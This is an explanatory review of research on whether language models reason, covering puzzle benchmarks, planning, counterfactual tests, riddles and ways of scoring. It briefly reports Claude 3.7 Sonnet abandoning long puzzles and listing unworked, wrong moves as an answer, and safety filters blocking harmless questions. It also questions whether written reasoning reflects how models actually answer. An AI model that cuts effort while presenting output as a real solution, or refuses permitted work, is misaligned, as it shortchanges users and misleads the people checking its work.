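In June 2025 a team at Apple published the best-known negative result on puzzles, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The team used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time.

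| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
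| Blocks World | Restack N blocks in a given order | Grows roughly in proportion to N |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens and gave 25 answers at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move and accepted valid solutions even if they were longer than necessary.

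On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored close to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call a "complete accuracy collapse". On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but close to the point of collapse they began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. When the researchers put a solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes.

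They concluded that reasoning models fail to develop "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the study as support for the long-standing criticism that language models cannot reason reliably on problems unlike their training data.

The experiment that gave models the algorithm is weaker evidence than it seems. The method for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook example that models can recite unprompted, so giving it to them adds little. The procedure for Checker Jumping tries every legal move in turn and backs out of dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have to search for the solution. The result is good evidence that these models had trouble carrying out long procedures, but not that they failed to use useful help.

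### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blaming the collapse on the design of the experiments. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, wrote most of the reply. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. It went viral anyway, and many readers took it as a serious rebuttal. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, pointed out that Lawsen had raised real problems with the Apple paper even though he was joking, so his arguments are worth checking one at a time.

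The first concerns output limits. The table shows how fast the Tower of Hanoi solution grows, using Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. The last column gives the chance that a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes the whole solution without an error. It uses the exact-match formula from the dispute over sudden abilities, applied to whole moves.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance that the whole list is right |
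|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost 0% |

No model could fit the answer to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle into 64,000 tokens, so a failure at that size is not evidence about its reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the list of moves for eight disks takes up only 4% of the allowance. Lawsen first put the limit at about seven disks, assuming that models wrote out the full list again at every step of their reasoning. They did not, and the calculation also confused five tokens per move with ten. In the corrected version, Lawsen puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks and concedes that most models collapsed before nine.

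Lawsen then argued that the models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that broke off a list "to avoid making this too long". Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, found independent support for this when he reran part of the experiment for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed the wrong moves without working through them. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only answers in the requested format, but a careless list in that format would still count as a failure. Choosing to stop early is a good explanation of why the models wrote less on the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain why the collapse began at seven or eight disks.

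The objection about River Crossing is correct. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing at those sizes. They have now dropped those sizes from their results. They reply that their finding still holds because most models already failed with three pairs, typically making an illegal move at about the fourth of 11 crossings.

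Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle, ten times each. With a boat for four, it reliably solved the puzzle for as many as 100 pairs. With a boat for three, it often failed on four pairs and did worst on five. A larger boat makes the puzzle easier, so the success with 100 pairs does not disprove the failures with the smaller boat, but it does show that a long answer alone is not enough to make a model fail.

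Finally, Lawsen changed the answer format by asking for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. Shojaee and colleagues object that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compare the models to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integrating by hand. Chan answers that a person faced with 1,023 moves would also write a script, and that this would not show a lack of reasoning.

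A correct program is good evidence that a model knows the method, though the model may have memorised the program. A correct list shows that the model can carry out the method hundreds of times without a slip. The program is enough for someone who only wants the puzzle solved, but the list is needed to test how far a model can follow a procedure unaided.

### Failures well inside the limits

Neither output limits nor unsolvable puzzles explain the failures on Tower of Hanoi with seven or eight disks, on River Crossing with three pairs, or on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

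Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found little benefit in having Gemini 2.5 Pro produce only a few moves per request, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks. On the largest puzzles it also used fewer tokens per request, even though each request called for only a short answer. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks. They rarely broke the rules, but moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

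Occasional slips at a constant rate can't explain the collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the puzzles with five disks. If it solved 95% of them, it got about 99.8% of individual moves right. At that rate it would solve about 66% of the puzzles with eight disks, but it solved almost none.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that fits better. They propose that small errors in the network's attention accumulate over the length of a task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q that counts the directions in which errors can go. With q set to 2, it reduces to

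accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. The next table compares this with a constant rate of slips. It is an illustration, with c counted in moves and both columns set to 95% at five disks.

| Disks | Constant rate of slips | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 90% | 52% |
| 7 | 81% | 16% |
| 8 | 66% | 4% |

Errors that build up smoothly can therefore look like a sudden loss of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of task with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. A version in which errors accumulate more slowly fitted about as well, so the fit is only moderate evidence for the mechanism. Whatever the cause, nobody should trust the model with eight disks if its accuracy falls from 95% to 4% in three steps.

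The causes also seem to differ between puzzles. *LEAD* (2026) separates choosing a wrong move from updating the position wrongly after a move. Most errors by OpenAI's o4-mini were wrong choices on the Tower of Hanoi but wrong updates on Checker Jumping, often in long rows of checkers of the same colour. Each disk has its own number, but every red checker is written as R, and networks of this kind are known to have trouble copying long runs of one symbol. Numbering the checkers might remove many of these errors, though nobody has yet tried it. If it did, part of the failure on Checker Jumping would come from the notation.

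Random sampling is not the main cause. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token, and it still collapsed. They write that it collapsed at roughly the same points, but their Blocks World results contradict this. With sampling, the model solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles and did not collapse until 30 blocks, whereas at temperature zero it collapsed at four. A decoding setting unrelated to the puzzle had a larger effect than most changes to the puzzle itself.

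Later models do better. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that GPT-5-mini, working unaided, solved an average of 73% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles across a range of sizes. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine, for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), that the collapse came from a training quirk in models now obsolete, and that models since GPT-5.5 do not have the problem. The article gives no scores to support this. However, Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5, an earlier model, wrote a 1,729-step plan for a puzzle about running a lift, and a checking program confirmed that it worked.

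### PlanBench and its successors

Kambhampati's group built PlanBench, the collection of planning puzzles behind many of the early negative results. It includes Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version on which GPT-4 failed almost completely. Corrêa and colleagues point out that PlanBench's Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Their small size makes GPT-4's failures more telling but a later model's success less impressive.

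Researchers disagreed about the first reasoning models. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple cite a 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1 by Kambhampati's group as evidence of a large improvement over earlier models. Marcus, in Communications of the ACM, credits Kambhampati as perhaps the first to show that o1 had the kind of problem the Apple team later documented. Both can be right, because a model can improve greatly on small puzzles and still fail on larger or disguised ones.

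*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models consistently beat ordinary ones on 300 plain and 300 disguised puzzles. The open model QwQ-32B did very well on both kinds, but it usually needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a disguised puzzle, far more than for a plain one. With a shorter token limit, it would have failed many of the disguised puzzles it solved. Llama Nemotron's score understates how many puzzles it solved, because it often gave its answer in a format the scoring program could not read.

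The newest PlanBench scores differ so much that they could support either side. La Malfa and colleagues gave each model 50 problems per set, three times. They tested the models alone and in a system where the model translates each problem into a formal language and a conventional planning program solves it.

| | Depots | Logistics | Mystery Blocksworld | Disguised logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
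| GPT-5.4 unaided | 21.3% | 49.3% | 33.3% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with a planning program | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash unaided | 99.2% | 96.8% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be so much worse at planning. The older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% over the same four sets, against about 28% for GPT-5.4. The difference may well come from how much the models reasoned before answering, but the experiment did not vary this. The grading adds some uncertainty. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched a reference solution, and when it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers to Mystery Blocksworld three times, the score varied by six points. It could also have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference. Neither problem looks big enough to explain a gap of 64 points.

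The middle row supports the second half of Kambhampati and colleagues' 2024 title, which said that models can't plan but can help planning. GPT-5.4 evidently understood the puzzles well enough to describe them formally. But on a set of Sokoban puzzles (pushing boxes through a maze) with very long corridors, the same system cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 78% to 20%.

Corrêa and colleagues avoided the grading problem by having a program check every plan. They also wrote new problems much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks. In their results, disguising the names hurts performance less than it used to.

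| Model | Solved with original names (of 360) | Solved with names disguised | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

This is the best evidence that the leading models no longer depend on familiar words to solve such puzzles. Familiar words still help, since every model did somewhat worse on the disguised problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on them, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

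The total also combines strong and weak results. Gemini solved all 45 problems in a puzzle about picking up spanners and tightening nuts, but only 16 of 45 about directing planetary rovers, where the best conventional planner solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any plan that worked. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and they judge that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage at it. The conventional planners also ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while the models needed large clusters of specialised chips. The claim that models "cannot plan" is therefore no longer true of the best ones, if planning means solving puzzles, but their reliability depends on the kind of puzzle.

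### Looking ahead inside the network

These scores don't show whether a network plans a later word or action before writing the earlier ones. The best-known evidence that it can comes from the Anthropic study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model added a second line ending in "rabbit".

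They found that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes, were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it gave up the rhyme and wrote a line that led sensibly to "green". Changing the planned word also changed the words before it, so the model was not just looking for a rhyme when it reached the end of the line. This is causal evidence of lookahead in one model, though over only one line.

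Studies that looked for planning in other models seem to disagree. *What's the plan?* reports implicit planning in 23 models and calls the mechanism universal. It used a simpler method, adding a vector to the activations at the end of the first line, and found that this could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. By contrast, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found that Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, improvised on the same rhyming task. When writing short programs, the model planned on some tasks and improvised on others.

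The two studies tested different things. Steering shows that a model *can* use information about a coming rhyme if researchers supply it. To show that a model plans a particular line on its own, researchers have to find the coming word in the unaltered activations and trace its effect on the words in between. A model can pass the steering test and still fail this stricter one. Hanna and Ameisen found that even larger models seldom planned far ahead in couplets, which suggests that models do plan in this stricter sense, but inconsistently.

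Neither result settles the dispute over puzzles, because a model could solve a hard puzzle by trying out moves over thousands of written tokens, with little lookahead in any single forward pass.

### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Kambhampati's group disputes the idea that when models solve puzzles in writing, their chain-of-thought contains the plan. Quanta Magazine reports that the group showed in 2025 that replacing correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not worsen a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. The researchers made this change in the training data. They trained small networks on mazes, each paired with the written steps of a search algorithm, and then trained others on mazes paired with steps from a different maze. The second set of networks found paths about as well as the first. Networks trained only on correct steps also sometimes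 wrote invalid steps before a correct path.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to give right answers after writing steps that make no sense for the problem. A trace that reads like a plan is therefore not enough to show that the model followed it. But the experiment used small networks trained from scratch on a single task. Large models are trained on a great deal of text in which later sentences depend on earlier ones, and their answers may depend on their written steps in the same way.

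Kambhampati suspects that it mostly does not. In his view, reasoning tokens make the model more likely to retrieve something close to a solution from its training, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. In a 2026 position paper, his group asked researchers to stop calling these tokens "thinking". Quanta Magazine also cites a 2024 New York University experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning.

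The tests with filler showed that meaningless tokens can help, but on two-hop questions they helped much less than real steps. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different models, but the difference is hard to explain unless naming the middle step itself helps. The long traces on Mystery Blocksworld suggest that written reasoning can also help less directly. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* links them to a gradual change in how the network represents the disguised terms. Text can help in that way even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

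Deleting steps is a more direct test of whether an answer depends on them. In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested leading open reasoning models this way. According to Quanta Magazine, between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on answers to mathematics questions, and removing half of them barely hurt performance. The other 40% to 70% had more than a minimal effect, and even that range may understate how many steps matter, because models often repeat and check their work. If a model works out the same number twice, deleting either calculation alone doesn't change the answer, even though the answer may depend on having one of them.

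OpenAI replies that anyone can read the reasoning. Bubeck said that the model that solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026 "is reasoning like a human would", and that the company had released its chain-of-thought. In fact, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Even the original text would not have settled the matter, because a convincing written argument may not be what produced the answer. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and for Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to describe their reasoning faithfully.

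Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold the raw reasoning of their models, which also affects some of the evidence on puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning to see which disguised puzzles it recognised, and saw that it often solved Blocksworld by first putting every block on the table. If they were reading a summary, the model may have recognised more puzzles than they could see from it. Outside researchers can delete or alter reasoning steps in open models, but they cannot do this with the models that solve the hardest problems.

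## Altered questions, repeated trials and claims about generalization

Researchers commonly take a kind of question that models have often seen in training, change it so that memory no longer helps, and compare the scores. Disguising the names in a planning puzzle is one example. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls the changed versions counterfactual tasks. One is addition in base 9, where 35 + 46 makes 82 instead of 81. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition should do about as well in either base, while a model with habits that fit only base 10 should do worse in base 9. GPT-4 and the other models in the study beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did worse than on the familiar ones, which suggests that they had learned both general procedures and habits specific to the familiar versions.

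Memory is not the only possible cause of a lower score:

drop in score = lost help from memory + extra difficulty + chance

Base 9 is harder for most people too, and a model can lose several points on a short test by chance. Before researchers can attribute a drop to memorization, they have to show that difficulty and chance explain little of it. They can check difficulty by giving both versions to people, and reduce the effect of chance by asking more questions.

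### School problems with new numbers

The best-known test of this kind is now mainly of historical interest, because its newest models date from 2024. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions, and had 25 models answer every test in written steps. They also made versions with extra clauses that lengthen the problem, and others with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives the average scores of four models.

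| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one question with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

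Scores stayed close to the originals when only the names were changed, but fell when the numbers were changed. Scores also varied across the 50 tests, and Gemma 2 9B's best and worst results differed by more than 12 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as support for the hypothesis that language models match patterns from their training data and are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning".

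Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) reanalysed the published scores and found that most of the variation could be due to chance. If each answer is like a weighted coin toss, as in the earlier calculation for AIME, Gemma 2 9B's scores on 100 questions should have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Across the 50 tests it was 3.0, slightly less than expected from chance alone. Chance also explains why scores spread out more on the longer problems, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had read as a sign that pattern-matching was becoming harder. Chance variation is largest at 50% accuracy, so the spread grows as accuracy falls towards that level.

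The drop in scores from the original questions to the new ones is also less certain than it looks. Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately and found that three did significantly worse on the new questions, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Two of the four significant differences may be clerical errors. The published table gives Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version exactly the same score and spread on the new questions, although they differ by 17 points on the originals. The same is true of Llama 3 8B, the one model that seemed to improve.

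With only 100 original questions, a significance test would often fail to detect a real loss of five or six points, so a non-significant result does not prove that there was no drop. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual error bars are too small on tests of this size. Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a general decline when they combined results from seven models from different families.

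Part of that decline may come from harder arithmetic. In the one template the paper prints in full, the total ranges from 100 to 500, but the original question used 62. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made addition errors as the numbers grew. From this they estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that template by 4.5 points, close to its overall loss of 5.9, but would lower Llama 3 8B's by only 0.8.

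In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that arithmetic was not the main problem. They checked the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its answers and found 98.9% correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about two points, but the model's score fell by eight. They concede that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, which they reject. They argue that someone who understands a grade-school question will almost always get it right, so treating each answer as a weighted coin toss makes little sense. When only the names in a question changed, Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed it after solving the earlier version.

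If a model solves a problem but fails a slightly altered version, that is good evidence that it is unreliable, but weaker evidence that it memorised the original. A model that can only just solve a problem may fail after any small change, whether or not it has seen the original.

By contrast, every model did significantly worse when the questions included irrelevant clauses. GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points and o1-preview's by 19, drops far too large to attribute to luck or arithmetic. Some models did no better even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question. However, Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on these questions, and pupils may also assume that any number in a school problem is relevant.

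In *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues later repeated the test with harder problems and somewhat newer models. They wrote five new versions of each of 115 competition problems and adjusted the numbers by hand to keep the difficulty the same.

| Model | Original problems | New numbers | All five new versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
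| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 92.5% | 85.2% |
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 57.4% |

R1's drop is too large to be luck. If it solved new versions 92.5% of the time and the originals were no easier, it would have less than one chance in 5,000 of solving all 115 originals. Memory of the published problems is a likely cause. But R1 solved most problems in all five versions. If its errors had been random slips, it would have done so for only 68% of problems. It did better than that, so its failures were concentrated in particular problems. Most of its score seems to have come from methods that work with new numbers, with memory adding several points.

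### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The dispute over analogies is harder to settle, because the altered questions also required a new kind of work. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 and 57 students letter-string problems. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" becomes "i j k m", because the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. GPT-3 did better than the students overall. It also beat another group of 40 students on a new set of number puzzles modelled on a standard intelligence test. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies.

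The ordinary alphabet is common in training text, so critics replaced it. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, put the letters in an arbitrary order beginning "x y l k w b f z t n". One rule replaced the last letter of a string with the next letter in this order, so "x y l k" became "x y l w" and "b f z t" became "b f z n". Some problems used the letter two places along instead. GPT-3 did worse on these problems. Lewis and Mitchell found in 2024 that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all did much worse with altered alphabets, while people did about as well as before. They saw this as evidence that the models' ability was less general than people's.

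In reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed the models' errors to difficulty with counting. To find the letter after "t" in a scrambled alphabet, a model has to work out where "t" is in the list, and language models of the time were poor at counting items. GPT-4 did significantly worse than people without code, but about as well as people when it could write and run code, which it used to look up positions.

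Lewis and Mitchell's test isolates the effect of an unfamiliar alphabet better than the original test does, because the rules stay the same. Their human scores show that the new alphabet is not much harder for people, but it could still be much harder for a language model. The test with code removes the extra work of counting, and the result is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rules. It doesn't show that counting alone had caused the failures, because Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the answer in the test without code, but let it reason in writing in the test with code, which it usually did. Letting it write out its steps without code would have separated the two effects.

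Newer models can do the task. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five of these models on the scrambled alphabet in November 2026, with 600 problems at each step size. Human participants had earlier averaged 51.5% on the two-place problems.

| Model | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
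| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the one-place problems. A researcher who had tested only GLM-5.3 could still have reported that language models fail at analogies when the alphabet changes. The averages also combine very different results for different rules. Qwen3.8-27B repaired a faulty two-place sequence only 3% of the time, although it solved most of the other problems.

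Newer models may also have seen the scrambled-alphabet problems in training, because Long and colleagues used the same single ordering as the earlier studies, whose problems have been public for years. A new ordering would be a better test.

### Riddles without the trick

Making the altered question easier than the original avoids the problem of extra difficulty. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles in *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026). One riddle asks how an egg can still be in the basket after six people each take one of six eggs. The usual answer is that the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over.

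The researchers gave both versions to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 adults, who each answered six questions.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

People found the altered riddles much easier, so difficulty can't readily explain why the models did worse on them. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the drop was significant for all nine models. The errors suggest that the models relied on memory, since in about 91% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, they looked for a trick that was no longer there. Given the first 40% of each genuine riddle, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43% of them almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it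 was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

This is stronger evidence of reliance on memory than GSM-Symbolic provides, but it applies to quick answers. The prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, and the researchers report that no model used an extended reasoning mode. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be an exception, because the researchers left its settings at their defaults and users could not switch off reasoning in its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Hidden reasoning might explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 10 points. The results therefore can't support the paper's general conclusion that current models lack flexible reasoning. GPT-5.4 got fewer than half of the altered riddles right, but it almost never failed in the scrambled alphabet when it could reason at length.

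More reasoning might not correct every such error. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) asked models whether conclusions followed from premises. In one example, the premise was that 2 + 2 does not equal 5, and the conclusion was that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. Most people reject that inference, but it is valid in classical logic, and the reasoning models nearly always accepted inferences of this kind. Some ordinary models that wrote out their steps came closer to everyday judgment. Whether the reasoning models failed depends on whether the tester is measuring them against classical logic or everyday judgment.

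### One set of answers, several scores

Researchers who agree on the questions and the answers can still summarise the results in very different ways. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four similar questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran 18 models six times on each question.

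Besides pass@k, which rewards a single success in k attempts, they report *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If a model has a chance p on each independent attempt, then

pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each of four independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct (pass@4) is 99.99%, and the chance that all four are correct (pass^4) is 66%. The strictest score in the study requires four correct attempts at each of the four questions in a group, or 16 in all.

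| Model | One attempt | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 86% when all 16 had to be right. The middle column measures what models *can* do and the last measures what they do *reliably*, so a headline could report that leading models solve every kind of easy question or that they fail one group in seven.

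Kelly and colleagues' description of the gap between those two columns as a lack of consistency is misleading for the best model. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four attempts and 97.5% right all four times. It was almost perfectly consistent but failed about 11 of the 544 questions nearly every time, and each of those failures spoils the score for a whole group. With so few failures, a few ambiguous questions or faulty answer keys could also noticeably affect the result. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right.

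The failures also have less to do with reasoning than the word "exam" suggests. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its all-16 score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points overall because its provider's safety filters blocked some harmless questions. In 8% of wrong answers, or fewer than 1% of all answers, a model solved the familiar version of a question instead of the altered one or accepted a false premise. But most of the questions did not invite that mistake, so the figure does not measure how often models would make it on altered riddles.

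The choice of questions affects all of these scores. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the results don't estimate how often models fail simple questions in ordinary use. They also kept only groups in which at least three of four people had solved the first question. People answered 90.8% of those first questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-attempt scores. Nobody tested people on all four questions in a group. If their errors were independent, they would get all four right about 68% of the time with one attempt at each. The true rate is probably higher, since someone who understands one question will usually understand the others, but 100% is not a realistic human baseline.

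Models do far worse on some other questions that people find easy. On the 85 visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% and the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.

### One model, two test setups

ARC-AGI-3 tests generalization directly by putting a model in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

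The adapted setup is better evidence of what Astra can do, but the standard setup is better for comparing models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, almost nine points more than Astra. Comparing that 79% with Astra's 100% on the adapted setup would reverse the ranking. Both setups show progress since March, since even Astra's lower score is about 70 points above any frontier model's score at the launch.

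## How conditional results become general headlines

GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Anyone who repeats the score without mentioning the setup turns a conditional result into a general one. Researchers often do this themselves in a paper's title or abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor had a language model classify the abstracts of about 18,600 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, then corrected for the classifier's estimated errors. In about 52.5% of the abstracts, the conclusions were about AI as a category rather than the models tested. In the uncorrected data, the odds of such a conclusion rose by 23% with each year of publication, which would raise a share of 50% to about 55% in one year.

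In an invented case, a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini with no reasoning mode, tools or web search, and the researchers conclude in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A journalist then writes that AI fails at clinical diagnosis, and a doctor reasonably believes it. Both understood what they read, but the abstract had already left out which model was tested and under what conditions.

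Few of those papers are about the disputes over reasoning, but some papers in these disputes have several public versions, and comparing them shows where the conditions were dropped.

### Two titles for one failed experiment

Balesni and colleagues published their work on two-hop questions in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*. By November 2025, they had retitled it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. Both versions include the same experiment, in which models failed to combine two invented facts from separate documents without writing out steps.

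| | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Result with two invented facts | Models "completely fail" | Models "completely fail" |
| Gap between answers with and without written steps, on real facts | Supports the curse | May be shrinking as models grow |
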